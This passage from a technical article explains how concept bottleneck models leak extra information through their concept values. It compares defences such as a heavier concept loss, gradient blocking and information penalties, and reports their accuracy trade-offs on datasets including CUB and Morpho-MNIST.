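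This is the best evidence that hard concepts resist leakage even when training strongly favors it. The stochastic model is normally trained jointly, so a task gradient was probably available, but it did not produce a useful code. The result may depend on λ and the gradient estimator, which the experiment did not vary.

### Defences and what they give up

Debole and colleagues say it is still unclear whether leakage is always worth avoiding, since in some settings it has made models more robust to interventions. When concepts must keep their stated meanings, several methods can reduce leakage.

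**A heavier concept loss** makes wrong values more expensive. Ragkousis and Parbhoo trained soft models on digits described by their shape (Morpho-MNIST) and on CUB with only 45 concepts:

| Training | Concept accuracy, digits | Label accuracy, digits | Concept accuracy, birds | Label accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, λ = 0.1 | 83.4% | 98.2% | 94.2% | 72.3% |
| Joint, λ = 1 | 87.9% | 95.0% | 94.8% | 69.4% |
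| Joint, λ = 100 | 90.6% | 56.1% | 95.0% | 64.1% |
| Hard, independent | 89.9% | 46.3% | 94.8% | 56.1% |

On the digits, raising λ from 0.1 to 100 increased concept accuracy by 7 points and reduced label accuracy by 42. Much of the lost accuracy was probably leakage, but a heavy concept loss also suppresses legitimate help from the label. In soft models, Parisini and colleagues found that leakage scores levelled off above zero as λ increased, and that training often failed when λ was above about 10. Hard models should respond better, because with a large enough λ, any wrong concept value adds more to the weighted concept loss than it takes off the label loss.

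**Blocking the task gradient** prevents the label loss from training the concept predictor to output wrong values that help predict the label, but it also prevents that loss from improving the concepts. The label predictor also needs to train on true concepts. If it trains on predicted ones, it can still learn that a missing "fur" means "dog", even when the concept predictor missed the fur through ordinary error.

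Adding unannotated concepts to hold the missing information is a less dependable remedy. In Mahinpei and colleagues' toy model with soft concepts, an extra unit did not consistently learn the missing third sign and sometimes carried information about the other two.

Almudévar and colleagues use an **information penalty**, which discourages a concept value from carrying information about the photograph beyond the true concept. For a binary concept, this pulls the continuous value towards +3 or −3, depending on the annotation, so the soft concept becomes almost binary. Compared with an ordinary soft model, the strongest penalty reduced label accuracy from 73.8% to 70.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.6% to 73.5% on CUB. Concept accuracy on CUB fell by half a point. The penalty would act much like a heavier concept loss if applied to hard values, since a hard value can carry extra information only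 through its errors.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* penalises all the information that the concepts carry about the photograph, including the information they are meant to carry. In hard models, the penalty lowered concept accuracy by 0.2 to 1.3 points on CUB and on AwA2, a collection of animal photographs. Label accuracy changed by between −1.3 and +0.3 points on AwA2. On CUB, it rose by about half a point with joint training and by nearly five points with independent training. In independent training, the label loss never reaches the concept predictor, so the larger gain is not evidence that the penalty removed leakage.
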